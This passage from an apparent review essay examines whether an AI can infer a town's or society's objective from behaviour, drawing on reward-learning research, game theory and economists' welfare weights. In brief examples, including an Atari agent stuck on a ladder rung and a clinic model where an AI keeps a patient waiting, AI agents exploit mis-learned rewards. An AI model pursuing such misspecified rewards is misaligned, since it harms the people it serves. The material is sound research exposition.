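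A wrong model can still predict behaviour well. If the household saves for 119 months and buys a house in the next one, a model in which it simply enjoys saving is right more than 99% of the time. A model in which it is saving for a house, but which gets the timing of the plan slightly wrong, could easily do worse. Even a model that predicts behaviour correctly in every possible experiment may not capture what people value. Someone who looks at their phone all night might do so with any phone and any bedtime, and still wish they didn't.

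### Learning from biases

Biases can also help an observer who understands them. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, simulated people with eight kinds of irrationality, including short-sightedness, optimism and Boltzmann noise, in 20 random environments with ten states each. They then calculated how well an observer who knew the bias could infer the true reward. At the right strength, seven of the eight biases revealed more than perfect rationality did. (The exception was a distorted perception of gains and losses.)

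A driving simulation shows how this can happen. A driver who plans seven steps ahead merges between two other cars regardless of how much they care about speed, so an observer learns almost nothing about that preference. A driver who plans three steps ahead also merges if speed matters little, but overtakes by going off the road if it matters a lot. With four possible rewards, watching the short-sighted driver gave about as much information as the answer to one yes-or-no question.

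The benefit depends on modelling the bias correctly. When Chan and colleagues treated systematically biased people as Boltzmann-rational, the inference was sometimes worse than no inference. In one grid, a short-sighted person went to a small reward nearby because the larger one was beyond their horizon, and the observer concluded that the small reward must be nearly as good as the large one. But in many cases, knowing the type of bias without knowing its strength gave much better results than assuming Boltzmann-rationality.

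These were all simulations in which the researchers had chosen the biases. The results are a good reason to study human error, but they don't answer Mindermann and Armstrong's question of how an observer could find out which biases people have.

Schwarzer and colleagues propose Supervised Reward Inference, a method that learns the link between behaviour and goals from examples. It needs many tasks with known true rewards and records of how people behave in each. One neural network summarises the behaviour, and another uses the summary to predict the reward of any state. No one has to specify whether the behaviour is rational. Schwarzer and colleagues prove that, with enough data and a flexible enough network, the resulting policies become as good as the evidence allows. If two goals always lead to the same behaviour, the method can only average over them.

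The test used a simulated robot arm, with scripted behaviour in place of human behaviour. A score of 1 means the arm, or the object it has to move, reaches the goal, and 0 means it gets no closer than where it started.

| Task and observed behaviour | Learned reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a point, after seeing the arm circle a wrong one | 0.93 | 0.96 |
| Move an object, after seeing the arm circle a wrong point | 0.78 | 0.90 |
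| Move an object, after seeing the arm only reach towards the goal | 0.82 | 0.90 |

Imitation methods scored zero or less in all three cases, unsurprisingly, since the behaviour they imitated never achieved the goal. On an older benchmark of small gridworlds, the new method scored close to the maximum for six types of flawed behaviour, with and without added noise. This is strong evidence that an AI can infer the reward despite large, systematic errors in behaviour, without a hand-written theory of those errors.

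The method needs a lot of labelled training data. In the main experiments, this data covered 1,280 tasks, each with 100 demonstrations and 10,000 states labelled with their true rewards. With 80 tasks and 100 labelled states per task, the score for moving an object was only 0.02. The behaviour must also come from the same distribution in training and in use. When the labelled states didn't cover everywhere the arm might go, the learned reward sometimes had false peaks that a policy could exploit.

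For a town, the main obstacle is obtaining the labels, which record what people actually wanted. Chan and colleagues used simulations because collecting pairs of behaviour and reward from real people would require experimenters to determine first what those people wanted, and any wrong assumption the experimenters made about human error would end up in the data. The normative assumptions would then be in the labels instead of the planner. This may be acceptable for small tasks, because researchers can tell participants what to aim for. The long-run proposal would need examples of whole societies whose goals were already known.

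### Means that look like ends

The last gap is that an observer may conclude that people like saving, studying or queueing when they only put up with these things for what comes later, as the household does when it saves for a house. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) shows that an AI that makes this mistake can produce the worst possible outcome, even though the steps it rewards are useful.

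The example has three states, which could describe a clinic. A patient is normally on a waiting list, with a reward of 0. Each day they ask for an appointment, they have a small probability ε of reaching the waiting room, where a day has a reward of −1. They can then stay another day or move on to treatment, which has a large reward M and puts them back on the waiting list.

The best plan is to always move on. The resident then spends 1/(1 + 2ε) of their time on the list and ε/(1 + 2ε) in each of the other two states. They earn an average of ε(M − 1)/(1 + 2ε) a day, which is 0.97 when M = 100 and ε = 0.01.

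Now suppose an AI's learned reward is correct except that it gives the waiting room M/20, or 5, instead of −1:

| State | True reward | Learned reward | Relative value | Share of time, best plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting list | 0 | 0 | 0 | 98.0% |
| Waiting room | −1 | 5 | 97.1 | 1.0% |
| Treatment | 100 | 100 | 99.0 | 1.0% |

Under the learned reward, always moving on earns (0.01 × 5 + 0.01 × 100)/1.02 = 1.03 a day, while staying in the waiting room earns 5. Treatment still has by far the highest reward, but each treatment is followed by about a hundred days on the list. So the AI keeps the resident in the waiting room permanently. The true average is then −1, the worst any policy can do. With these numbers, any learned reward above 0.99 for the waiting room has the same effect.

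The error comes from confusing reward with value. The waiting room is unpleasant, but its relative value is almost as high as that of treatment because treatment comes next. Marklund and colleagues study learned rewards that mix the two:

learned reward = (1 − β) × reward + β × value,

up to a change of scale and zero point. In the clinic, a β of just over 2% is enough to trap the resident. They prove that for any fixed β above zero, however small, the worst outcome follows if M is large enough and ε small enough. Two features of the environment create the danger: the best states are hard to revisit, and some states with a high value but a poor reward are easy to stay in.

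This confusion can arise when people compare short stretches of behaviour. Skalse and colleagues prove that if people judge each stretch by the rewards within it, enough noisy comparisons determine the reward of everything that can happen. Marklund and colleagues suppose that people also consider where a stretch leads. If two one-step stretches start in the same state, the starting reward cancels, and the choice depends only on the values of the states where they end. An algorithm designed for judgements based on reward then learns the value function, up to a constant. In the clinic with ε = 0.01, an AI that maximised this learned function would choose the waiting room whenever M was above about 1.01.

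Something similar happened when Ibarz and colleagues trained agents on Atari games with learned rewards. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, where the player has to use a ladder to get a key, the agent climbed to the top rung and stayed there.

Long-run frequencies also lead to value being mistaken for reward when people can switch freely between the recorded states and choose by consequences that the records leave out. The argument from the Luce choice rule then applies with value in place of utility, so the long-run frequency μ(s) is proportional to exp(V(s)) and the log-frequency estimate returns the value V. Marklund and colleagues give the example of Alice, who chooses vegetables over ice cream for her health. If she does so on four days out of five, the estimate gives vegetables a reward log 4, or 1.39 units, higher than ice cream, as if she preferred the taste. An AI using this estimate would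 cook more vegetables when it should look for healthier ice cream.

The log-frequency estimate is wrong in a different way when shares depend mainly on how long things last. In the clinic, it puts the waiting list 4.6 units above both treatment and the waiting room, because residents spend a hundred times as long on the list. An AI that maximised this estimate would leave everyone on the list, for an average reward of 0.

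Records of actions offer some protection, because the inversion formula corrects for foresight. Even the hobby reward for the footbridge, which skips this correction and treats repairing as an end in itself, ranks every plan for the old bridge correctly, because it compares each action only with the alternatives in the same state and so gives nothing extra for being in a promising position. This protection may be fragile. Marklund and colleagues cite 2024 work by Knox and others, which found that agents did poorly when the learned reward only approximated such a comparison.

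A more direct remedy is to learn reward and value separately. *Reward Learning* (Van Roy, 2025) describes a model that scores each stretch by the rewards within it plus the value of the state where it ends, and fits both functions to people's choices. When two stretches end in the same state, the value terms cancel and the choice depends only on the rewards along the way. An experimenter can show people such pairs, but a town's records contain only the stretch each resident lived through, so the observer has to guess the alternative.

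## Whether a society has an objective to infer

The ambiguities discussed so far would arise even if the town had only one resident. With many residents, there may be no single reward function to infer, or there may be one that none of them would endorse.

### People who want nearly the same thing

The premise is most plausible if everyone has a slightly distorted version of the same reward function. Noothigattu, Yan and Procaccia (2021), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning From Like-Minded Teachers*, study this case. The shared reward is a weighted sum of features with weights w*, and person i has the weights

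wᵢ = w* + ηᵢ,

where the noise ηᵢ comes independently from the same distribution for everyone. Each person acts perfectly by their own weights, and an observer sees one stretch of each person's behaviour. The motivation comes from John Rawls, who compared morality to grammar. Speakers know the rules of their language but make slips, and people may likewise share a "moral grammar" that they follow only roughly.

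The observer averages the features over everyone's behaviour, discounting later steps, and looks for a policy that produces the same averages. Because reward is linear in the features, two policies with the same feature totals earn the same reward. The matching policy therefore earns about as much, by the shared weights, as a person picked at random. The first theorem gives the number of people this takes. Suppose there are d features, each at most 1 in size, w* has length at most 1, and γ is the discount factor. If the policy matches the observed averages to within ε/3, each stretch is long enough, and the number of people is at least

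72 d ln(2/δ) / (ε²(1 − γ)²),

then with probability 1 − δ the policy's shared reward is within ε of the average person's. With ten features and a discount factor of 0.9, total reward can range from about −32 to 32. Getting within 1 unit with 95% confidence then takes about 266,000 people, each observed for 44 steps. Most towns are smaller than that, but this is a worst-case bound.

The average person also does reasonably well. Someone picks the worse of two plans only if noise in their weights reverses the ranking, and a small amount of noise can only reverse a small difference. The second theorem uses this to bound the expected loss, and the bound grows with the noise and in proportion to the number of features. Observing more people doesn't remove the loss, because the average still includes their mistakes.

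Noothigattu and colleagues proved, to their surprise, that in the worst case no cleverer algorithm can do better, even with infinite data. Suppose each resident chooses between three designs for a plot of land. The first adds a unit of garden and a unit of play area, the second adds two units of garden and removes one of play area, and the third does the reverse of the second. If the shared weights on garden and play area are both 1, the first design is worth 2 and the others are worth 1 each. But if individual weights vary around the shared ones with a standard deviation of 1, each design is the favourite of about a third of the residents. With two more features, quite different shared weights can produce exactly the same three-way tie and make another design the best, so no one can tell from the votes which design is best.

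An algorithm can sometimes do better than the average person in problems like this one, if it is given the features of each option and the noise distribution. In simulations with 500 people, the algorithm of Noothigattu and colleagues reliably found the best option in some cases where fewer people chose it than chose either alternative. The log-frequency estimate would have failed in those cases because it ranks options by popularity.

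These results support the premise well, but only under their assumptions. The noise has to be centred on something worth pursuing. If most people share a prejudice, it becomes part of w*, and Noothigattu and colleagues warn that learning from such a group may lead to undesirable behaviour. Each person in the model also acts in a separate copy of the environment, so people can't interfere with one another.

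A more speculative argument extends the hope to people who disagree. A pizza lover and a seafood lover want different dinners, but both want tasty food. If human preferences generally converge at a high enough level of abstraction, humanity might resemble a very noisy agent with a shared aim such as flourishing. Factions with different tastes would gain power at different times, those tastes would roughly cancel out, and the shared aim would advance, which could help explain why life has mostly improved. But it is hard to get from the abstract aim back to a decision. Two people can agree that the world should be good and disagree about which situations are good, and an AI told to pursue "flourishing" would still have to decide between them.

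### Two workshops on a stream

Now suppose that people affect one another. Two workshops, A and B, share a stream, and each either filters its waste water or dumps it. Their monthly payoffs, with A's first, are:

| | B filters | B dumps |
|---|---|---|
| A filters | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| A dumps | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. Dumping pays more whatever the other workshop does, but both do better if both filter than if both dump.

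Auletta, Ferraioli and colleagues (2010) analyse the long-run behaviour of such games in *Mixing Time and Stationary Expected Social Welfare of Logit Dynamics*. Under logit dynamics, a process they credit to Blume, one player is picked at random at each step. That player makes a Boltzmann-rational choice without looking ahead, judging each action by its payoff if the other players keep their current actions.

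Some games have a *potential*, a function Φ of the joint outcome that changes by exactly as much as the payoff of whichever player moves. For the workshops, set Φ to 0 when both filter. If A starts dumping, A gains 2, so Φ becomes 2. If B then does the same, B goes from 0 to 1, so Φ becomes 3. The stationary distribution of a potential game is

μ(x) = exp(βΦ(x)) / Z,

where Z makes the shares add up to one. As with the three cafés, the flows between outcomes balance, here because Φ changes by as much as the mover's payoff. With β = 1, the workshops divide their time as follows:

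| Outcome | Total payoff | Potential | Share of time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both filter | 6 | 0 | 2.8% |
| Only A dumps | 5 | 2 | 20.6% |
| Only B dumps | 5 | 2 | 20.6% |
| Both dump | 2 | 3 | 56.0% |

The log-frequency estimate recovers the potential exactly, apart from a constant, and ranks the outcomes in the opposite order to total payoff. It scores both workshops dumping 3 units above both filtering, although each workshop is better off when both filter. Together the workshops now earn an average of 3.35 a month. An AI that maximised the estimate would keep both dumping and reduce this to 2.

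Choosing more carefully would not help the workshops either. They would earn 4.5 between them if they acted at random, but only 2.65 if β doubled to 2. This differs from the earlier problems with noise, where more reliable choices were better evidence of what people wanted.

Real neighbours look ahead, make agreements and retaliate, so the 56% isn't a forecast. But the problem with the inference doesn't depend on that number, and records of every decision wouldn't solve it. From such records, an observer could work out that dumping gains a workshop 2 when the other filters and 1 when the other dumps. The harm from the *other* workshop's dumping would remain unknown, because neither workshop can change it by its own choice. Suppose that one workshop's dumping cost the other nothing if the other filtered, and only 1 if it dumped too:

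| | B filters | B dumps |
|---|---|---|
| A filters | 0, 0 | 0, 2 |
| A dumps | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

The workshops would behave as before, but the total payoff would now be lowest when both filtered. Auletta and colleagues use another example to make the general point that the potential determines the whole process, but calculating welfare requires the payoffs themselves. For the stream, an observer would need to see what a workshop does when it can influence the other's waste, for example by paying for a filter.

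### Timing and contests

Frequencies also depend on when people decide. In *Logit Dynamics with Concurrent Updates for Local Interaction Games*, Auletta, Ferraioli and colleagues (2012) study players who all choose at once, each responding to the previous outcome. If the workshops chose this way, the paper's formula implies they would both dump 58.7% of the time and both filter 5.5% of the time. The estimated difference in reward would fall from 3 to 2.37, although the payoffs are the same.

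The effect is larger for two friends who would each gain 2 units from being in the same café and don't mind which one. If they take turns to decide, they are together 88% of the time. If both decide every morning based on where the other was the day before, they are together only half the time, and all four combinations are equally frequent, so one can't infer from the frequencies that the friends want exactly the same thing.

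Players with opposed interests can also produce equal frequencies. Suppose a traffic warden chooses one of two streets to patrol, and a driver chooses one to park in illegally. If they choose the same street, the warden gains 1 and the driver loses 1. Otherwise, the driver gains 1 and the warden loses 1. In this game, known as matching pennies, if one player moves at a time, each of the four outcomes occurs 25% of the time at every noise level. The log-frequency estimate is therefore flat, as if neither player cared about the outcome. Yet at β = 1, whichever player reconsiders picks the better street for themselves 88% of the time.

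Matching pennies has no potential. The driver moves away from the warden, the warden follows, the driver moves back, and the warden follows again. Each move gains 2 for the player who makes it. A potential would have to rise by 8 over this round trip and still end at its starting value. Therefore, no function of the outcome can rise every time a player makes a move that benefits them.

The order of events does show the conflict. Each of the four moves in this cycle happens in 11% of steps, and its reverse in only 1.5%. In a potential game with one mover at a time, every change is as common as its reverse, and Auletta and colleagues note that this is true only of potential games. An observer could therefore look for changes that are more common than their reverses as a sign that no single function explains what people do, at least if they behave roughly as in the model. Finding that changes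 and their reverses are equally common would be much weaker evidence for the proposal, since this is also true of the two workshops.

The flat estimate is correct about the total payoff in matching pennies, which is zero in all four outcomes. But if an AI could end the chase by building a free car park, it couldn't use the estimate to work out how much either person would value that.

### The representative individual

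Economists have long disagreed about whether to treat a population as one person. Many models of a whole economy replace all consumers with a *representative individual* whose choices match their combined choices. Kirman (1992), in *Whom or What Does the Representative Individual Represent?*, wrote that the representative individual "deserves a decent burial". Inferring an implicit objective for a society also treats it as one individual, so Kirman's four objections matter here too.

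One objection is that consistent individuals can form an inconsistent group. Hugo Sonnenschein, Gérard Debreu and Rolf Mantel found that the total demand of consumers with textbook preferences keeps only three general properties of individual demand: it has no jumps, it respects the overall budget, and it depends only on relative prices. The group may choose total x when it could have had total y, and later choose y when it could have had x. No reward function that ranks one total above the other can explain both choices without noise, and treating either choice as noise would count it as a mistake when nobody made one.

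One can avoid this by making special assumptions, for example that everyone has the same tastes and divides their spending in the same proportions at every income. Kirman says few economists would find such assumptions plausible.

The representative may also react differently from the group when something changes, because the change affects some people more than others. In the workshop example, the estimate can correctly predict the response to a fine but fail when the workshops get a chance to solve their problem together. If the town fined each workshop 3 for dumping, the potential would become 0, −1, −1 and −3, and the pair would spend 56% of the time both filtering. An observer could predict this correctly by subtracting the fines from the log-frequency estimate. But if the town offered a binding agreement that required both to filter, two workshops that were both dumping would each gain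 2 by signing, while an observer who treated the estimate as their shared preference would expect them to refuse.

Kirman's most serious objection for an AI is that the representative may prefer situation *a* to situation *b* while every individual prefers *b* to *a*. Kirman credits the first numerical example to Michael Jerison, who in 1984 described two consumers with fixed shares of total income. It is unclear how much this matters in markets, since Jerison notes in *Nonrepresentative Representative Consumers* that the known examples depend on fine details. The workshops example is more robust, because the ranking stays reversed when the payoffs change slightly.

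A model with a representative individual is also hard to test, because when it fails, the fault could be in its account of how people behave or in the assumption that one person can stand for everyone. People who behave in simple ways can produce complicated patterns when they interact, and a single person invented to explain those patterns may need very odd preferences. An observer who infers a bizarre reward function from a town's records might therefore have learned more about how the residents interact than about what any of them want.

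Jackson and Yariv (2018), in *The Non-Existence of Representative Agents*, study when an average of people's utility functions has the same form as the individual functions. When each person consumes their own goods, this happens only if utility is linear in those goods and the differences between people enter as a separate additive term. Most standard utility functions do not meet this condition.

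Even for goods that everyone shares, averaging can change the form of a utility function. Suppose two residents each judge a gamble over a given percentage of the shared reward the same way, however large that reward is. Their coefficients of relative risk aversion are constant, at 0.2 for one and 0.8 for the other. The equal-weight average of their utilities has a coefficient of 0.76 when the shared reward is 0.01, 0.50 when it is 1, and 0.24 when it is 100. The average utility therefore implies less caution as the reward grows, although neither resident becomes less cautious.

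This is a smaller problem for the proposal than for economic models, because the average is still a valid reward function and a flexible enough algorithm could represent it. But an analyst who fitted a formula meant for one person to a crowd would get the wrong answer.

### Whether a system's purpose is what it does

In public debate, the idea of reading an objective from outcomes is often expressed by the slogan "the purpose of a system is what it does". The management consultant Stafford Beer was using it by 1979. He wanted people to start from what an organisation does, instead of what its leaders say it is for. He also admitted that purposes come from the observer, and joked that the railway near his home in Wales existed to discourage him from travelling.

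The blogger Scott Alexander criticised the slogan in 2025 and then answered his readers in *Highlights From The Comments On POSIWID*. One of his examples is a hospital that cures about two thirds of its cancer patients. The slogan would imply that the hospital's purpose is to cure two thirds of them. Alexander proposes to judge such claims by their predictions. If someone offered the hospital a cheap and easy way to cure more patients, it would eventually accept. If its cure rate were rising to 70% and someone offered to lower it back to 66%, it would refuse. The aim of curing as many patients as possible predicts both responses. The actual cure rate depends on that aim and on how hard cancer is to treat, just as the dust in the room depended on more than the resident's taste.

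His other main argument is about groups that work against each other. In San Francisco, some organisations build shelters for homeless people, and others try to stop the police from forcing people into them. According to Alexander, both do roughly what they say, and their conflict prolongs homelessness. Someone who treated them as a single system would conclude that its purpose is to preserve homelessness, which neither side wants. The log-frequency estimate has the same flaw, because it gives the highest reward to the outcome at which the opposing efforts usually balance. That outcome may be a fair compromise, or it may reflect which side has more money (see *How economists have inferred objectives from outcomes*).

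Aashish Reddy defends the slogan as a rule of thumb in *Come On Scott Alexander, Obviously The Purpose Of A System Is Sometimes...*. He argues that outcomes are good evidence of a system's purpose when the system could change them by changing its structure, and poor evidence when the problem is simply hard. A civil service that rewards caution could reward speed instead, so its slowness is some evidence of its purpose. He also argues that individuals have goals and systems have purposes. If a system's purpose had to be somebody's goal, it would be unclear whether the goal of the founders, the present leaders or the staff counted.

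This is a sensible way to study institutions, but it doesn't give an AI a target. The workshops could change the outcome by making an agreement, so dumping could count as the purpose of their arrangement under Reddy's test. Neither workshop has dumping as a goal, and an AI meant to help them would have to take their own goals into account.

A system can return to the same outcome after people push against it even if nobody is pursuing that outcome. Dust returns after someone cleans, and any process with a single long-run distribution returns to it after a disturbance. Some defenders of the slogan point out that systems often return in this way, but an increase in effort against the disturbance would be better evidence that people are pursuing an outcome. A thermostat, for example, turns up the heating when someone opens a window. Finding a similar response in a society requires records of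 what people do as well as of what happens.

In another reply, Leah Libresco Sargeant suggests asking whether the system would switch if it could have the good effect without the bad one. The hospital would gladly cure everyone, and the workshops would gladly sign an agreement. Alexander finds the test interesting but asks how it applies to a charity whose board, staff and donors would all like to help the poor without paying the chief executive, while the chief executive would not. The answer depends on who is asked. The test also concerns a choice that nobody has yet faced, so the charity's past accounts can't settle it.

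### Whether humanity has an objective

Sornette, Lera and Wu (2026) argue in *Why AI Alignment Failure Is Structural* that humanity "lacks a coherent, self-consistent objective function". In their view, wars, colonialism and environmental destruction are normal results of many agents pursuing conflicting aims, rather than failed attempts to reach a common one. They point out that modern agriculture produced more food but also destroyed the livelihoods of many smallholders. Whether that was an improvement depends on whose welfare counts.

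If an objective just means a function that explains behaviour, conflict alone doesn't prove their claim. The workshops are in conflict, yet their potential function explains their behaviour exactly. The warden and the driver have no such function. Whether a real society is more like the workshops or like the warden and the driver is partly an empirical question, and we can't settle it from the history of wars. The evidence is much stronger against the idea that humanity pursues an objective its members share.

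Sornette and colleagues also use Arrow's impossibility theorem to argue that there is no coherent way to define society's best interest that is also fair and non-dictatorial. Kenneth Arrow showed that no rule can turn every possible set of individual rankings into a consistent ranking for society while meeting a few conditions that seem reasonable. But his theorem applies to rules that use only rankings. Adding up the workshops' payoffs also uses the strength of their preferences, and assumes that one workshop's unit is worth as much as the other's. The theorem doesn't rule this out, but the assumption has to be justified by something other than the records of what the workshops did.

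Sornette and colleagues accept that life expectancy and productivity have risen greatly without a shared objective. They attribute this to technology and to institutions that let societies function while people disagree. This is an encouraging precedent for AI systems that help people without first working out what society wants. But Sornette and colleagues think this progress depended on delays and local separation, which gave incompatible goals room to coexist, and they expect advanced AI to remove much of that room.

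They do allow for one common aim, that humanity should survive, but they treat it as a limit on what may happen, not a guide to resolving conflicts. In the town, that aim would stop an AI from poisoning the reservoir, but it wouldn't settle whether the AI should spend the budget on the footbridge or the clinic.

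## How economists have inferred objectives from outcomes

Economists have inferred objectives for whole economies, tax systems and political parties. Their problem is easier than the town's because they usually assume they know what each person wants, such as more consumption and less work. They look for the weight that society appears to give each person's utility.

### Negishi's theorem

In 1960 Takashi Negishi proved that a competitive market outcome maximises a weighted sum of people's utilities. Each person's weight is the inverse of their marginal utility, the utility they would gain from one more unit of consumption. An extra unit usually matters less to someone who already has a lot, so richer people get larger weights.

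Suppose two people share 10 units of goods. One consumes 9 units and the other 1, and each has the utility log c, where c is their consumption. Marginal utility is then 1/c, so the weights are 9 and 1, or 0.9 and 0.1 if they have to add up to one. To check this, let x be the first person's consumption and maximise

0.9 log x + 0.1 log(10 − x).

At the maximum, 0.9/x = 0.1/(10 − x), so x = 9. With equal weights, 1/x = 1/(10 − x), so each person gets 5.

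If the market had split the goods 7 and 3, the weights would be 0.7 and 0.3, and that split would be optimal too. The weights depend on what people owned when they started trading and on the assumed utility function. If marginal utility were 1/c^1.5 instead of 1/c, the 9–1 split would imply weights in the ratio 27 to 1.

*Negishi welfare weights in integrated assessment models* (Stanton, 2010) describes how to find the weights when there are many people. The analyst guesses the weights, calculates the gap between each person's consumption and what they can afford, adjusts the weights and repeats. In the example, equal weights would give the poorer person 5 units when they can afford only 1, so the next round would reduce their weight.

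Under the theorem's conditions, the market outcome is efficient, meaning nobody can gain without someone else losing. The conditions exclude cases like the two workshops on the stream, where people harm one another outside the market.

### Weights in climate models

The best-known use of Negishi's weights is in integrated assessment models, which combine a model of the economy with a simple model of the climate. Many search for the emission cuts that maximise welfare over several centuries. Some, such as Nordhaus and Yang's RICE, divide the world into regions. If such a model gives everyone equal weight and allows transfers, the optimum includes moving income from rich regions to poor ones until income per person is equal. Stanton quotes one group of modellers who feared that climate change would be "drowned by the vastly larger problem of underdevelopment".

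To prevent this, modellers first run the model without any trade or transfers between regions. They calculate each region's marginal utility in each period, use the inverses as weights, and run the model again. An extra dollar now counts equally in every region, so transfers no longer increase the total. *Optimal Carbon Prices in an Unequal World* (Lang, 2025) gives two reasons for this choice besides convenience. Modellers thought large transfers were politically unrealistic, and they wanted a single global carbon price, which reduces emissions at the lowest monetary cost.

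The modellers inferred weights from the existing distribution of income and used them to choose an untried policy, which is a close precedent for a maximising AI.

Stanton objects that the weights make human welfare count for more in richer regions. The models are also inconsistent, because they treat a dollar as worth less to richer future generations but not to richer regions today. Few users of the models know this, since modellers tend to describe the procedure in technical terms such as equalising "the shadow price of capital".

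To find out how much the weights matter, Lang ran a version of RICE with 12 regions and no transfers between them:

| | Negishi weights | Equal weights, one carbon price | Equal weights, regional carbon prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price per tonne of CO₂ in 2025 | $25 | $29 | $5 (Africa) to $338 (US) |
| Total industrial emissions, compared with Negishi weights | – | 5% lower | 21% lower |
| Peak warming | 3.00 °C | 2.93 °C | 2.60 °C |

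Africa's Negishi weight in 2025 is about 70 times smaller than that of the US. Marginal utility in this model is 1/c^1.5, where c is consumption per person, so a 17-fold gap in consumption is enough to produce that ratio. Africa has the highest climate damage relative to its economy and the fastest population growth. Yet when Lang gave Africans no weight and everyone else equal weight, the carbon price was almost the same as with Negishi weights.

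Under some simplifying assumptions, Lang shows that the Negishi price is a wealth-weighted average of the prices each region would prefer. Lang calls this "one dollar, one vote". Equal weights lead to something close to one person, one vote.

The rate at which the model discounts future welfare has a larger effect on the price. When Lang reduced it from 1.5% to 0.1% a year, the Negishi price rose from $25 to about $100. This rate is also a kind of weight, since it determines how much the welfare of future people counts.

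Nordhaus, whom Lang quotes, has written that one can interpret optimisation with Negishi weights either as a simulation of markets or as a way to compare policies by their effect on welfare. He adds that if the initial distribution is ethically unacceptable, the maximisation is "purely algorithmic". Stanton replies, in effect, that the models still present their results as the best course of action. Lang treats the Negishi solution as a description and the equal-weight solutions as the ones that maximise welfare. The equal weights come from utilitarian ethics and could not have been inferred from market data.

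### The weights implied by a tax system

A government chooses its tax system, so the system should be better evidence of an objective than a market outcome is. Economists use the *inverse-optimum method* to find the objective that would make the existing taxes optimal. This reverses the standard theory of optimal taxation, which goes back to James Mirrlees and derives the best taxes from a social objective.

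Suppose the government takes one more euro from everyone above a certain income and shares the revenue equally among the whole population. It collects less than one euro for each person above the threshold, because people near the threshold now keep less of what they earn from extra work and so work less. If they cut back enough, total revenue even falls. If the existing taxes are optimal, a small change like this makes no difference to welfare. The harm to people above the threshold, multiplied by their weight, must therefore equal the benefit from the revenue. For high incomes this gives

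average weight above the threshold = 1 − a × ε/(1 + ε) × t/(1 − t).

Here t is the tax rate on an extra euro of earnings, and ε is the elasticity of labour supply, the percentage by which people work more when their take-home pay per hour rises by 1%. The number a measures how quickly the number of people falls towards the top of the distribution. The average weight in the whole population is 1.

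Bourguignon and Spadaro (2008), in *Tax-Benefit Revealed Social Preferences*, applied the method to France using a 1995 household survey and a computer model of French taxes and benefits. The highest tax rate on extra earnings in their data was 57%, including health insurance contributions, and *a* was about 3, as estimated from tax returns. With these numbers, the formula gives an average weight at the top of 0.64 if ε is 0.1 and −0.33 if ε is 0.5.

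Their full calculation for single workers has the same pattern. With an elasticity of 0.1, all the weights are positive and fall as income rises, but with an elasticity of 0.5, the richest 5% have negative weights. The weights at the top turn negative at an elasticity of about 0.35, or about 0.75 if health insurance contributions don't count as taxes. French studies have found elasticities of 0.1 to 0.2 for men and about 0.5 for married women, so the evidence doesn't settle whether France's elasticity is above the threshold.

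A government with negative weights for the rich would want to take money from them even if it had to burn it. A negative average weight also means that the top tax rate is so high that cutting it would raise revenue, so the rich and everyone else could gain. Bourguignon and Spadaro offer three explanations:

- The government believes that people hardly change how much they work when taxes change.
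- It really does put a negative value on the welfare of the rich.
- It isn't maximising anything.

They find the last two explanations the most likely, and suggest that taxes may result more from political forces than from any well-defined social objective. If the first explanation is right, the negative weights reflect a belief rather than a preference, as with the resident who doesn't realise how long a room stays clean.

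Bourguignon and Spadaro treat the weights as a new way to describe a tax system. They also mention a 1984 study in which Ahmad and Stern found that India's indirect taxes implied negative weights for some people, and then worked out reforms that would benefit everyone. Ahmad and Stern took the implausible objective as a sign that the taxes needed changing. An AI that adopted the inferred objective would have treated those taxes as optimal.

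### What Dutch parties propose

Existing taxes result from many compromises, so a party's own plans might be better evidence of what it wants. By an unusual Dutch tradition, all major parties send detailed tax and benefit proposals to the CPB, a government institute for economic analysis, before every national election. *Redistributive Politics and the Tyranny of the Middle Class* (Zoutman, Jacobs and Jongen, 2016) uses the inverse-optimum method to calculate the weights that each party's proposals imply.

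The published paper, *Revealed social preferences of Dutch political parties* (Jacobs, Jongen and Zoutman, 2017), reports that every party gives more weight to people with middle incomes than to the poor, and a weight close to zero to the rich. The earlier version, by Zoutman and colleagues, found slightly negative weights for the rich, with top tax rates above the level that would raise the most revenue. The numerical difference is small, but a negative weight means that a party wants the rich to have less, rather than caring very little about them.

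No party puts the poor first, which is also surprising, since an extra euro presumably matters most to them. The researchers' political explanation is that middle-income groups manage to lower their own taxes at the expense of both the poor and the rich.

The weights also hardly differ between the parties' proposals and the existing tax system. This is probably because each party starts from the existing system and proposes changes it thinks voters will accept, not because parties that compete for votes over redistribution have almost the same values. An observer who inferred objectives from these proposals would then mostly be measuring the existing system. Jacobs and colleagues treat their results as a description, and the published version of their paper uses the term "political weights" where the earlier version used "social welfare weights".

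### Weights as the price of redistribution

*Measuring economic efficiency using inverse-optimum weights* (Hendren, 2020) calculates the same kind of weights for the United States but uses them differently. The weight for an income level is the government's cost of making people at that level one dollar better off through the tax system. If nobody changed their behaviour in response to taxes, the cost would always be one dollar.

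Hendren used all US income tax returns from 2012, together with published estimates of how people respond to taxes. Giving a dollar to the lowest earners through the tax system costs the government about $1.15, because some people adjust their earnings to qualify for a larger tax credit. Giving a dollar to the highest earners costs only about $0.65, because they earn more when their tax rate falls and pay tax on the extra income. Taking a dollar from the poor would let the government give 1.15/0.65 = $1.77 to the rich, while taking a dollar from the rich would fund only $0.57 for the poor. These costs are the weights on each income group, and all of them are positive, so no change in taxes alone would make everyone better off.

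Economists can use these weights to test other policies. Suppose a new policy benefits poor people by $100 and costs rich people $150. The unweighted total is −$50, but the weighted total is 1.15 × 100 − 0.65 × 150 = +$17.50. The policy passes because providing the same $100 through taxes would cost the rich $177.

Hendren applies the same test to economic growth. Average US household income after federal taxes rose by about $18,300 between 1979 and 2012, but most of the gains went to people with high incomes. If the government had used taxes to spread the gains equally, the increase would have been only about $15,000. By this measure, Austria and the Netherlands do better than the US, although their average incomes are lower.

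Hendren does make a limited recommendation. A policy that fails the test is a bad choice, because some change in taxes would be better for everyone. This conclusion doesn't require any view about how much the poor *should* count. Someone who thinks the poor should count ten times as much as the rich could accept 1.77 as the current price of redistribution and still want the government to redistribute more at that price. The price matches society's preference only if the government has already chosen the taxes it considers best.

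Hendren warns that the weights are "not structural", meaning they change with the economy and with the taxes themselves. The calculation is accurate only for small changes, and it assumes that tax changes don't affect wages. An AI that treated the weights as fixed would be using outdated weights once its own policies had a large effect.

### Learning a policymaker's rule from decisions

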